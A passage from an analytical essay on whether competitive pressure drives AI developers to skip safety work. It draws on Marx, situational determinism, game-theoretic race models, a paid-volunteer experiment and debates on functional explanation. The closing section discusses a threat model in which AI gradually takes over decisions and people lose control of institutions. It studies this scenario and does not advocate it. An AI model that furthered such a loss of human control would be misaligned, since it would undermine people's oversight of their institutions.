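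Several apparent remedies fail or fall short in the model. More productive AI makes the problem worse, because each firm hopes to win sales from the others, and these gains cancel out once every firm has it. A universal basic income raises demand by the same amount whether or not a firm automates, so it does not change the firm's decision. A tax on profits does not change it either, because it shrinks the gain and the loss in proportion. Retraining and profit-sharing help only partly. A tax on each automated task does work if it equals the loss that the firm imposes on its rivals, which is 8 in the five-firm example.

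These results follow from assumptions that may not hold. If displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, automation would add to demand and firms would automate too little. The example also depends on AI being only moderately cheaper than people. A worker's lost spending cannot exceed the wage, so if AI cost almost nothing and were easy to introduce, the firms would jointly profit from automating everything, though the workers would still lose. The paper also does not test the model on data. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas mention that the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026 and that its chief executive gave AI as the reason. But companies have motives to blame AI for layoffs they wanted anyway, as a reader of Ganz's post pointed out.

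Ganz's comparison with Marx is only partly right. In the basic model, a firm loses no customers by keeping its workers, and automating is worth 1 to it even if none of its rivals automates, so fear of falling behind plays no part. An owner who cared about his staff could keep them, earn slightly less than his rivals, and survive for as long as the industry did. In Marx's example, the same owner goes bankrupt while the industry prospers. Owners in the model are tempted to automate but not forced to, so their good will matters more than it does in Marx's example.

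An argument about unsafe AI can use either mechanism. A company that skips a test keeps the time it saves, while people everywhere share the risk. This resembles the layoff model. But the claim that developers will be reckless even though they would prefer caution depends more on what happens to a careful company when its rivals move ahead, so Marx's and Crotty's accounts are closer to it.

### When a situation leaves one way out

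Marx was confident he could ignore an owner's character, and some later writers have tried to say when that is reasonable. Popper, who rejected prophecies about history, thought social scientists could often explain an action from the "logic of the situation" without knowing much about the person. In *Rule following expertise and rationality*, the economist Richard Langlois notes that for Popper such explanations might need only trivial psychology, but he cautions that situations are not always so simple.

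In 1972, the philosopher of economics Spiro Latsis used the term "single-exit situation" for one in which only one course of action lets the agent survive. His main example was a firm in a perfectly competitive market, where many firms sell the same product at a price none of them can influence. A firm that doesn't produce as cheaply as the others goes out of business, so an economist can predict what it will do without asking what its managers want. Latsis called this approach situational determinism. In *From substantive to procedural rationality*, Herbert Simon explains that the rival approach, economic behavioralism, does need a psychological theory of choice. Simon himself studied how people in complicated situations settle for an option that is good enough. Nightingale (1994), in *Situational determinism revisited*, finds the distinction between the two approaches useful for showing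 how strongly economists want deterministic models, though he accepts a criticism of Latsis's philosophical argument for behavioralism.

Debra Satz and John Ferejohn gave this idea a more general form in 1994. They argued that rational choice theory, which explains actions as the best means to an agent's ends, often works as a theory of the agent's surroundings. Protevi (2016), in *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn*, quotes their main condition, that the theory is most credible "under conditions of scarcity, where human choice is severely constrained". Besides firms, Satz and Ferejohn cite political parties, whose behaviour is easier to predict than that of individual voters, and peasants close to starvation, who avoid risk because one bad harvest could kill them. In such cases, a different person in the same position would behave the same way. People need not calculate anything,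 as long as they act as if they did.

Satz and Ferejohn warned against inferring from these cases that people always think like this. The philosopher Philip Pettit had a deeper objection. According to Ferejohn (2003), in *Symposium on explanations and social ontology 1*, Pettit held that a genuine causal explanation of an intentional action must follow the way people actually deliberate, and that they deliberate with the concepts their culture gives them. The objection makes little difference to prediction where a market would ruin anyone who chose differently. It matters more where people could survive several different choices, because what they decide then depends on how they understand their position. Executives who describe AI development as a race may make different decisions from executives who don't.

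### How tightly AI developers are constrained

In 2026 the most capable AI systems come from a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and several developers in China. This market is far from perfect competition, which has many small sellers. Each company can watch the others, and a large one can influence what its rivals do, which a mill owner with hundreds of competitors could not. In the layoff model, having fewer firms encourages restraint because each bears more of the harm it causes. But two rivals can compete as hard as twenty if most of the rewards go to whoever is ahead.

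Profit margins also vary. In Marx's example, the old method cost the employer eleven of every twelve shillings he took in, so a price cut of twopence per article was enough to make him lose money. Google and Meta earn large profits from advertising and could pay for months of extra testing without risking closure. OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to support them, so a delay would hurt them more. Competition may therefore press much harder on some companies than on others, and the companies most able to wait are not necessarily the ones that most want to.

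Marx wrote in *Wage Labour and Capital* that the cheapest seller is sure to drive the others from the field, but he was describing goods "of the same quality". AI systems differ in quality, and a bank or hospital may pay more for one that makes fewer mistakes or protects its data better. A careful developer can therefore win customers that a careless one cannot. But this protects safety work only where the buyer benefits from it. A bank gets no better service from a system that is less likely to help a stranger make a weapon, so competition for customers gives a developer little reason to reduce that danger.

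Investors can keep a company alive through years of losses that would have bankrupted a Victorian mill, but the company has to persuade them at each funding round that it is keeping up with its rivals, because they can put their money elsewhere. Ganz makes a similar point about bankers, who would object if a benevolent boss decided to stop making profits. Some companies have arrangements that give their leaders more freedom. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so other shareholders cannot remove him. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors may weigh the public good against shareholders' returns. But these arrangements cannot oblige new investors to pay for the next model.

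One way to judge the result is Satz and Ferejohn's test of imagining different people in charge. Anthropic's founders cared about safety, yet they too decided to sell products and build leading models, so the situation seems to have mattered more to that choice than the people did. It is much less clear that the situation also determines how long a company tests a model, which tests it runs, or what result would make it hold the model back. Crotty's theory is about pressure to spend, and a company that has to buy more computing power to stay at the frontier may still have several ways to use it, some much safer than others.

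A determinist can answer that time is the exception. If a few weeks decide who leads, a company cannot spare a week for testing, and the pressure to invest becomes pressure to skip tests. That would be true if a lead of a few weeks were permanent, or if customers and investors would not come back to a company that had fallen slightly behind. If leads change hands often, as they have among the large AI companies, most of them can survive a short delay. A company could also leave the frontier and sell smaller or more specialised systems, so losing the race usually does not mean going out of business.

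### Is capitalism the cause?

Ganz draws a socialist conclusion from the layoff paper. He thinks its proposed tax does not go far enough and that a system with such results needs social coordination of investment, including decisions about how fast to automate and what happens to displaced workers. Similarly, according to Orhangazi and Dymski, Crotty's study of these dynamics led him to propose "liberal socialism" in his final work.

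One objection is that states race too, including states that are not capitalist. Ganz himself lists countries' desire to keep up with their rivals as a problem. The Soviet Union competed with the United States in nuclear weapons for decades without private firms or shareholders. In 1979 the American international relations theorist Kenneth Waltz explained such competition without mentioning profit. He compared states to firms in a market, because each has to look after itself when no government stands above them all. On this view, a world of socialist states would still have races unless the states trusted one another or had a common authority.

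Marxists have traced rivalry between states to capitalism. Marx called "After me, the flood" the watchword "of every capitalist and of every capitalist nation", and Lenin later argued that the rivalry of the great powers grew out of their companies' competition for markets, raw materials and places to invest. The Soviet Union is harder to explain this way, and some Marxists respond by denying that it was socialist. Tony Cliff, a British Trotskyist, argued in the late 1940s that it was state capitalist. He held that military competition with the West forced its rulers to put heavy industry before the needs of workers, much as the market forces an owner to reinvest his profits.

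Cliff's account fits the facts of Soviet industry fairly well, but accepting it means conceding much of the objection. If a state without private owners or a domestic market becomes capitalist because a rival threatens it, then the underlying cause is the rivalry. A Marxist could still say that capitalism makes such rivalry worse by giving companies a stake in it and by spreading competition into every industry. This more modest claim may well be true. For example, an American company that sells AI to the armed forces has an interest in alarming reports about China, and its government may take them seriously.

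The history of nuclear production suggests that safety can suffer without a profit motive. In 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Soviet plutonium works at Mayak and contaminated a large area of the Urals. The American plant at Hanford released radioactive iodine over the surrounding farmland in the 1940s. Governments owned both plants and wanted plutonium quickly. Secrecy is another possible cause, because neighbours who knew nothing could not complain. The two cases therefore don't prove that military rivalry was to blame, but they make it doubtful that public ownership alone would make an AI laboratory careful if its government feared losing to another country.

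Competition also compels states differently from firms. A firm that keeps losing money closes, but a state that falls behind in a technology usually survives, though poorer or weaker than it hoped to be. Only the prospect of military defeat threatens a state in a way close to bankruptcy. The claim that a state must race therefore depends on how likely defeat is and how much one AI system would change that likelihood, and governments have very little evidence for estimating either.

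## Game models of a race to deploy

A government or company that fears a rival has to decide how to act without knowing what the rival will do. Game theory studies such decisions mathematically. A game consists of players, the options open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. A Nash equilibrium is a combination in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice. A theorist can use this idea to explain a race that nobody wanted without appealing to a law of history, because each player does as well as it can given what the others do. This kind of explanation attracted Jon Elster, who proposed in the 1980s to rebuild Marxism on game theory. But the theorist has to assume the payoffs, and a small change in them can change the result completely.

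### Two games that differ in one payoff

Suppose two developers each choose whether to test a system fully or skip some of the tests. The table gives one developer's payoffs, and its rival faces the same ones. For now, only the order of the payoffs matters.

| | The rival tests | The rival skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| This developer tests | 3 | 0 |
| This developer skips tests | 4 | 1 |

A developer gets 1 more by skipping testing, whatever its rival does, so both skip and get 1 each, instead of the 3 each they would get if both tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the layoff model. Trust cannot solve it, because a developer would skip even if it were certain its rival would test.

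Now suppose that skipping tests against a careful rival yields a payoff of only 2, perhaps because an accident might destroy much of what the winner hoped to gain.

| | The rival tests | The rival skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| This developer tests | 3 | 0 |
| This developer skips tests | 2 | 1 |

Each developer now prefers to test if the other tests and to skip if the other skips, so both outcomes are equilibria. Game theorists call this an assurance game or a stag hunt. With these payoffs, a developer should test whenever it thinks its rival is more likely than not to test, so a false belief about the rival can be enough to start a race. Inspections that let each developer see what the other is doing might be enough to prevent one. In the prisoner's dilemma, inspections would also need a penalty for skipping.

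Writers on AI disagree about which game describes a race to deploy. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, although a developer may face both games in deciding when to release a system.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a very strong version of the prisoner's dilemma argument. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's capability multiplied by a number for how intense the rivalry is. Safety work slows capability growth, which "forces all players to defect from the safety optimum". But the formula leaves out the damage an unsafe system might do. A country that maximised this measure of security would cut safety work to the minimum even if the rivalry number were zero, so the formula assumes the neglect of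 safety that the argument attributes to rivalry.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the prisoner's dilemma to reject it. It argues that advocates of racing overestimate what the winner gains, and that one country's racing makes its opponent more likely to race.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) puts both games in one model. Two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and a state that races runs a 15 percent risk of a catastrophe that would harm both. If the states are nearly level and fear each other's victory more than the catastrophe, the only equilibrium is for both to race. As the catastrophe gets worse, the model becomes an assurance game, and if it is bad enough, each state pauses whatever the other does. In a lopsided case, the leader pauses because it expects to win anyway, and the laggard races because it sees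 a chance to overtake. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. Roussel and colleagues nevertheless concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited.

### Racing to the Precipice

An early formal model of an AI race, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), has a safe equilibrium. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how many precautions to take. Its score is its skill minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's precautions determine the chance of a disaster, which is equally bad for everyone. Another parameter, enmity, measures how much each team minds a rival's success.

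In one example, two teams each consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and skill can add as much to a team's score as dropping every precaution would. If nobody knows how skilled anyone is, both teams take half of the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If skill can add twice as much, or if the teams mind each other's success only half as much, both take every precaution. If the teams in the first case know one another's skill, the chance of disaster rises from 50 percent to two thirds, because a team that is only slightly ahead cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

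### Careful and unsafe developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the race over many rounds instead of as a single decision. A careful developer pays a cost *c* in each round and needs *W* rounds to reach supremacy in some area of AI. An unsafe developer avoids the cost and moves *s* times as fast, so it finishes in *W*/*s* rounds, but with probability *p* it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned. In each round the two developers share market revenue *b* in proportion to their speed. Whoever finishes first wins a prize, *B*, which is split if they tie. Han and colleagues compare average payoffs per round, so a prize won sooner is worth more.

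If the race is short and the prize is huge, *b* and *c* hardly matter. Take as the unit what a careful developer earns per round against a careful rival, which is half the prize spread over *W* rounds. The other payoffs follow:

- Two unsafe developers also split the prize, but they get it *s* times sooner and each keeps its share with probability 1 − *p*. Each expects *s*(1 − *p*).
- An unsafe developer that races a careful one takes the whole prize, and expects 2*s*(1 − *p*).
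- The careful developer in that race gets 0.

If *s*(1 − *p*) < 1, or equivalently *p* > 1 − 1/*s*, developers as a group do better when all of them are careful.

To see how developers would behave, Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 of them, who race in pairs and tend to copy whoever is doing better. Safety has the advantage if a careful developer does better than an unsafe one against a rival that is equally likely to be either. The careful developer's two payoffs sum to 1 + 0 = 1, and the unsafe developer's sum to 2*s*(1 − *p*) + *s*(1 − *p*) = 3*s*(1 − *p*). Competition therefore favours safety only when *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*). Both results match the thresholds in the paper.

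If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast, the thresholds are risks of about 33 and 78 percent. Below 33 percent, all the developers gain by being unsafe, and above 78 percent, competition favours caution. Competition pushes developers towards something worse for them as a group only between the two thresholds. The table shows what happens at four levels of risk. At every level, a careful developer that races an unsafe one gets 0.

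| Chance of disaster | Each of two careful developers | Each of two unsafe developers | Unsafe developer against a careful one | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1.2 | 2.4 | Both gain by being unsafe |
| 60% | 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 70% | 1 | 0.45 | 0.9 | Assurance game, unsafe behaviour spreads |
| 90% | 1 | 0.15 | 0.3 | Assurance game, careful behaviour spreads |

One game changes to the other at *p* = 1 − 1/(2*s*), or about 67 percent, where a developer no longer gains by being unsafe against a careful rival. Between 67 and 78 percent, neither of two careful developers has a reason to become unsafe, but a population that learns by imitation still tends towards unsafe behaviour.

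The upper threshold gives only limited support to the view that the race argument is exaggerated. If skipping safety work made a developer only 10 percent faster, the dilemma would run from about 9 percent to 70 percent, because even a tiny lead wins the whole prize. More competitors also widen the range. With five developers and the original speed advantage, competition favours safety only above 94 percent.

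The model gives quite different results when the prize is far off. Revenue in each round then matters more than speed, and a developer can do well by starting carefully and then copying its rival's last move. With a revenue of 4, a safety cost of 1 and no chance of unsafe work being detected, this strategy has the advantage over constant unsafe behaviour once the risk passes 25 percent. But developers as a group would do better working unsafely until the risk reached 50 percent, so between those two levels competition makes them more cautious than is best for the group. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking, but they measure "social welfare" as the developers' average payoff, which leaves out the public.

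### When everyone suffers the disaster

In Han and colleagues' main model, the disaster falls only on the developer that took the risk. This fits a company ruined by the failure of its own product, but not the catastrophes that most worry people about advanced AI. They also tried a version in which a careful developer loses part or all of its earnings in a rival's disaster. In a short race the thresholds stayed the same, because the careful developer has already lost the prize to its faster rival and has almost nothing left to lose.

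Real developers have something to lose besides the race, at least their own lives. Suppose each one also has a business that earns ten times the unit above per round, and that a disaster would destroy it. Suppose also that the chance of disaster is 20 percent if one or both developers are unsafe. Two careful developers now get 11 each. An unsafe developer facing a careful rival expects 10.4, so it would do better to be careful.

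A developer's best response to an unsafe rival depends on who suffers the disaster. If an unsafe developer ruins only itself, a careful one keeps its business and gets a payoff of 10, more than the 9.2 it would expect from being unsafe too. Caution is then best whatever the rival does. If the disaster ruins both, caution no longer protects the careful developer. Its expected payoff is only 8, and it does better to be unsafe too. The result is an assurance game, in which each developer wants to be careful only if the other is. Having more to lose still makes caution attractive at much lower risks. Under these assumptions, competition begins to favour caution at a risk of about 24 percent, compared with 78 percent in the original race.

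Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result with firms that can change speed at any moment. They wrote the paper after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for companies to pace the development of frontier AI. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate and no government intervenes. If the more advanced firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate risks the firms may either race or hold back, and at high risks racing is no longer an equilibrium.

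The two firms care only about their own profits, so a risk low enough for them to race might be far too high for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the firms took the wider losses into account. They also find that secrecy makes restraint harder, since a firm that can hide its progress for longer can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, knowing more about rivals could make matters worse. The results differ because those teams choose their precautions once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and punish a breach by speeding up.

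Firms may race even when they would all share in a disaster. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Above a certain market size, the firms race even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. Dividing the same resources among more firms also shifts effort from safety to speed and makes disaster more likely once AGI arrives.

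### An experiment with paid volunteers

All these results assume that players respond to their payoffs, by calculation or by copying successful players. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, of whom 340 finished. Their main analysis covers 338 people and 2,888 decisions.

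Pairs of participants played rival companies. In each round, both chose at the same time between a safe option, which moved them one step forward, and an unsafe one, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won 100 units, worth £2. A winner who had chosen the unsafe option could then lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which they had chosen it multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

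Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that people would choose the safe option more often at 90 percent than at 60. But from the second round on, participants chose the unsafe option 56 percent of the time at both levels, and the difference between the levels was negligible, at about 0.03 standard deviations. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured separately by having them choose among gambles, didn't predict their choices either.

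The researchers added the 10 percent level later. The share of unsafe choices at that level was 64 percent, about a third of a standard deviation from each of the other levels. This is weak evidence that risk matters, because they ran the three levels at different times and South Africans made up 69 percent of the participants at the 10 percent level but only 23 percent at the 60 percent level. In a regression that adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the differences were no longer statistically significant.

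The odds that a participant would choose the unsafe option were more than twice as high if the opponent had just done so. This was the most consistent result, but it came from an exploratory analysis outside the registered plan. It can't show cause and effect on its own, because the opponent's last move was partly a response to the participant's earlier ones.

The evidence for the title's claim that falling behind drives people to be unsafe is much weaker. When both players had just chosen the safe option, each extra step ahead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the regression and not significant in another. After a participant's own unsafe choice, the estimates instead linked being ahead with more unsafe choices. The regression predicted individual decisions only slightly better than a constant rate of unsafe choices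 would.

Given the payoffs, players chose the unsafe option surprisingly often at 90 percent risk. Two players who were always safe could each expect 59 units, and two who were always unsafe could each expect 7. But a player who chose the unsafe option once in nine rounds against an always safe opponent would win by half a step, with only a 10 percent chance of losing the money. A player who feared being beaten this way had a reason to take a risk too. People did copy unsafe opponents, which fits that explanation, but the experiment cannot separate fear from imitation or a simple wish to win.

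It is doubtful how far any of this applies to AI companies. The participants played for a few pounds over about nine rounds. They had no customers, regulators or colleagues, and their choices could not hurt anyone outside the game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) puts frontier language models into the same race and reports that their strategies are more extreme than people's. If so, the payoffs alone do not determine how a player behaves, and forecasting what companies will do also requires evidence about the companies.

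### Measuring the payoffs

The models explain the race argument in terms of developers' choices. A developer that would prefer caution can still have good reason to skip tests, and anyone can check each step of the reasoning. But the models do not make this outcome inevitable. In Han and colleagues' short race, the same equations lead to unsafe behaviour when the risk is 60 percent and to caution when it is 90 percent. Anyone who claims that competition will produce unsafe AI therefore needs measurements to show which conditions the actual race meets.

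The chance of disaster is the hardest to measure. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent figure on surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. But those surveys are about the danger from AI as a whole, whereas the models depend on how much of that danger safety work would remove. If carefully and carelessly built systems were almost equally dangerous, skipping the tests would add little risk, and better testing would do little to protect anyone.

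How much speed developers gain by cutting safety work also matters. By Han and colleagues' formula for a short race, at a 15 percent risk, developers who become 50 percent faster are better off as a group when they all race. If they become only 10 percent faster, they are in the dilemma, and a rule that bound all of them would leave them better off. Companies presumably have some idea of how many weeks their own tests take, but outsiders rarely do.

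The size of the prize may be the easiest part of these models to argue about. In Han and colleagues' model, the first developer to finish takes the whole prize. If the loser kept 30 percent, the risk at which competition starts to favour caution would drop from 78 percent to about 56 percent. Roussel and colleagues likewise find more room for a pause when the winner's advantage is smaller. But developers act on the prize they expect, and their expectations may differ. A company that thinks the first powerful system will give its owner a permanent lead may see a prisoner's dilemma, while a competitor that expects to catch up within months may see an assurance game.

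## Explaining behaviour by its benefits

Game models explain unsafe deployment by the choices of developers who are each trying to do well. Some arguments about AI leave out these choices and go from the premise that a practice benefits a company, an industry or a state to the conclusion that it exists or persists for that reason. Anthropologists and Marxists relied on such functional explanations long before anyone applied them to AI, and their critics disputed how much had to be known about the feedback mechanism through which a practice's benefits produce or sustain it.

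### The rain dance

The Hopi of Arizona hold ceremonies to bring rain. Merton, the sociologist who studied multiple discovery, discussed them in a 1949 essay on practices that continue even though they don't achieve their purpose. He suggested that a rain ceremony strengthens the group by giving its scattered members a regular occasion to gather for a shared activity. He called this a latent function, meaning a useful effect that the participants neither intend nor recognise.

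Elster set out strict conditions for explanations of this kind in his book *Explaining Technical Change* (1983). A practice's effect on a group explains the practice only if:

1. The practice has the effect.
2. The effect benefits the group.
3. The people who carry on the practice do not intend the effect.
4. The group does not recognise the effect, or does not recognise that the practice causes it.
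5. The effect maintains the practice through a feedback mechanism that passes through the group.

The rain dance probably meets the first condition, since it brings people together for at least a day. It is harder to establish whether the dance makes the village more united for the rest of the year. A ceremony can also start quarrels, for instance over who leads it, and an observer would have to compare villages that dance with similar villages that have stopped. On the second condition, unity plausibly benefits people who farm in a desert and may have to share food after a bad harvest.

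The third condition holds if the villagers dance only for rain. If the elders call the dance to keep the village together, their intention explains the dance without a functional explanation. The fourth condition is doubtful because people often notice that a festival brings them closer. Elster included these two conditions to separate functional explanations from explanations based on what people want and foresee.

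Merton's account is weakest on the fifth condition. Unity could in principle keep the dance going, because a close-knit village might teach its children the dance more thoroughly and put more pressure on anyone who stayed away. Or villages without a dance might break up, and their people might move to villages that had one. Merton described neither process, and there is a simpler explanation. The Hopi hold some of their best-known dances in July and August, when thunderstorms are common in Arizona, so people who dance for rain often get it. Their belief that dancing works could keep the ceremony going even if the dance did nothing for unity.

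The philosopher G. A. Cohen made a similar complaint in an essay that Roemer (1986) reprinted in *Analytical Marxism*, a collection by Marxists who used the methods of modern philosophy and economics. He wrote that Merton tended to assume that finding a function for a practice already helps to explain it. In Cohen's example, a prophet visits ten communities that have no religion and are close to collapse. One community accepts his teaching and survives, while the other nine perish. The survivors did need a religion, but they adopted this one because they liked the prophet's looks.

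### Cohen's defence of Marx

Cohen nevertheless defended functional explanation, because he thought that historical materialism was inconsistent without it. Marx held that the forces of production explain the relations of production, which explain law and politics, but he also held that the influence runs the other way. A factory owner controls his factory largely because the law will stop anyone who tries to take it from him. If the law gives owners their economic power, it seems odd to say that economic power explains the law.

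In *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), Cohen answered that law has the content it does because this sustains a certain kind of economy. Similarly, he argued, relations of production exist because they promote the growth of the productive forces. The effect of law on the economy then doesn't count against Marx, because it is part of his explanation.

Cohen still had to deal with the order of events, since an effect cannot bring about its own cause. He used the example of shoe factories that grow large because large factories make shoes more cheaply. The savings come after the growth. But before any factory grew, it was already true that larger factories would save money, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. Cohen called this a dispositional fact, and because it exists first, it can explain the growth. He thought such explanations relied on "consequence laws", which state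 that whenever a practice would have a certain effect, the practice comes about. He applied the idea to history in three steps:

1. The level of productive power determines which relations of production would promote its further growth.
2. Relations that would promote its growth come about because they would promote it.
3. So the level of productive power explains which relations exist.

The second step is the consequence law. Cohen allowed for delays, since a ruling class may keep economic relations that suit it long after they begin to obstruct production.

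Another essay in Roemer's collection gives a reason to doubt that the law is true. The historian Robert Brenner argued that from the beginnings of settled farming until early modern times, property relations in most places discouraged growth. Peasants who had their own land and tools could feed themselves without competing in a market, so they had little reason to specialise or cut costs. Lords and peasants mostly tried to preserve existing relations, and Brenner concluded that capitalism emerged as an unintended result of their conflicts. If he was right, relations of production failed to promote productive growth for most of recorded history, and no mechanism could make the law true. Cohen could reply that no other relations would have allowed faster growth at the time, but that is very hard to check.

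### Knowing why before knowing how

Elster and Cohen debated this kind of explanation in *Theory and Society* (volume 11, issue 4, 1982). Elster wrote that unless Marxists knew the mechanisms at work among individuals, their claims about long-term change were "condemned to remain at the level of speculation". He wanted them to use game theory instead. According to Elster, Marx tended to explain trade union activity by the way it prepared workers for revolution. Elster asked why a worker would strike when he could stay at work and still get any pay rise the strikers won. Perhaps the worker expects to deal with the same colleagues for years and doesn't want them to let him down in return, or perhaps he has come to care about them. A researcher can tell these reasons apart, because if workers stand by one another even when they know exactly when their dealings will end, long-term self-interest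 cannot be the whole explanation.

Cohen replied that a person can know why something happened before knowing how. A child who knows nothing about friction or oxygen can still know that a match lit because somebody struck it. Someone who knows no genetics but sees one insect species after another become resistant to pesticides can reasonably conclude that resistance develops because it protects the insects. Naturalists before Darwin saw how well the parts of animals suited the animals' needs, and could infer that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. Darwin later explained how the usefulness of a feature makes it common.

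The comparison with naturalists is logically fair, but it helps Marxists less than Cohen hoped. Naturalists could compare thousands of species, but Elster pointed out that the rise of capitalism seems to be the only instance of the law Cohen used to explain it. Cohen also argued that game theory could explain the course of particular class struggles, but not why there was a bourgeois revolution or why there will be a proletarian one. No advanced capitalist country has yet had a proletarian revolution, so there is no such revolution for a theory to explain.

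By 1986 Elster had softened his position, admitting in his essay for Roemer that explanation by consequence laws was hard to fault in principle. He imagined a regime in which the ablest people of the lower class can rise into the upper class, which makes the country more prosperous. Prosperity makes the regime more legitimate, so ambitious people try to rise within it instead of rebelling. It also creates more openings for them, which completes the feedback loop. Elster accepted that a researcher who didn't know this mechanism could still explain why people rise in a particular country, using a well-established law that people rise wherever their rising would bring prosperity.

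Elster still worried that, in practice, Marxists can rarely find enough cases to establish such a law, and that a law with many cases behind it may rest on a mere correlation. In an example he took from the French historian Paul Veyne, poor people in the ancient world were resigned to their lot where their resignation was useful to their rulers. Elster attributed both the resignation and its usefulness to severe inequality, which led people to give up hopes they could not fulfil and also made their resignation valuable to the rulers, so its usefulness did not explain it. He concluded that searching for a mechanism was nearly always a better use of a researcher's time than collecting more cases.

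### What could serve as a mechanism

Cohen accepted that a mechanism would improve a functional explanation, and he described four kinds. In the shoe factory example, managers might expand because they foresee the savings. Some firms might instead expand by chance, or because their owners like the prestige of size, and then drive smaller firms out of business. A third kind is gradual adaptation through use, as when people adjust an old doctrine slightly each time they apply it to a new purpose. The last is self-deception, in which people act on a benefit without fully admitting it to themselves. Cohen's first and last kinds would fail Elster's third and fourth conditions, because Cohen counted foresight as one way for a functional explanation to work, whereas Elster treated it as a different sort of explanation. When testing an argument, what the explanation is called matters less than whether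 the author has identified any such process.

In 1982 Elster granted that "there can be no objection" to selection among competing firms as a mechanism. In replies to his students in *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9* (2004), the American sociologist Erik Olin Wright explained that competition can favour a feature that raises profits even if nobody adopted it for that reason. By 1986 Elster was more guarded. He compared firms and institutions to an arrow that can only move towards its target's current position. He thought institutions rarely have time to become well suited to their surroundings, because markets and societies change quickly.

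Elster's concession does little to support historical materialism, because societies do not go bankrupt in large numbers the way firms do. Cohen admitted that nobody had yet explained well how useful relations of production come about. One obvious suggestion is that the class that would gain from new relations fights for them. Wright and the philosopher Andrew Levine objected in 1980 that a class may have an interest in change but lack the strength to bring it about, and Cohen agreed that this was a good criticism.

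Wright goes further in his replies to his students. An acorn grows into an oak because its genes contain a programme of development. Marxists, he wrote, tried unsuccessfully to treat the history of society like the growth of a single organism, when it is more like the succession of species, which has no final adult stage. If he was right, no general feedback mechanism keeps adjusting societies to the needs of production, and at most particular mechanisms do so in particular places.

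The philosopher Justin Schwartz took a position between Elster's and Cohen's in the 1990s. He agreed with Elster that explaining something means showing the mechanism that produced it, and he thought Cohen's reliance on laws could not do this. But he did not think this requirement ruled out functional explanation in social science. Elster had worried that such explanations treat "capital" or "humanity" as a person with its own aims. Schwartz replied that one can discuss the effects of classes and institutions while accepting that they consist of people. His position seems the most sensible one for judging arguments about AI. A behaviour's benefit is a good reason to look for a mechanism, and authors who find one can keep their explanation.

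### Handing decisions to AI

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power. Economies, governments and cultures now respond to people partly because they rely on human work and thought. If AI does this work better or more cheaply, institutions will need people less and respond less to what they want. Kulveit and colleagues expect institutions to hand more and more decisions to AI because those that do will outcompete and replace those that resist.

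For companies, this argument includes two mechanisms, imitation and selection. A bank's managers can see that a rival approves loans in seconds with AI and copy it. If they refuse, the bank may lose customers and shrink, which is the selection that Elster accepted. Kulveit and colleagues also describe how one part of society can change another. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of the money on lobbying against rules that require a human decision. The profit then helps maintain the automation, as Elster's fifth condition requires, and anyone can look for evidence of this in lobbying records.

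The argument has no comparable mechanism for institutions without competitors. A slow court does not usually lose its cases to a faster one, and people cannot take their tax returns to another country's tax office. Ministers may still decide to save money, but they can reverse that decision, and voters can object to it. Rivalry between states puts some pressure on institutions, chiefly armies and intelligence agencies, but much less on family courts or schools.

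Even where competition is strong, a race argument holds only if handing decisions over to AI is itself what gives the advantage. Cohen criticised Marxists for assuming benefits without checking them. They claimed that everything the state did served capitalism, including welfare payments and legal protection for trade unions, and seldom asked what evidence would count against that claim. A bank might gain most of AI's advantage by having it read loan documents and recommend a decision, while an employee makes the final choice. If the employee's time costs very little compared with the loan, competitors would gain little by removing the employee from the decision.

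In *Minimalist Historical Materialism*, Joshua Cohen made a related objection to G. A. Cohen's theory. He argued that several different social arrangements may satisfy the same economic need, so the need cannot explain which of them exists. Yet the differences between them, such as how much freedom or political power people have, may matter most. Two ways of using AI might be equally profitable even though only one left people in charge, and competition would then not determine which was adopted.

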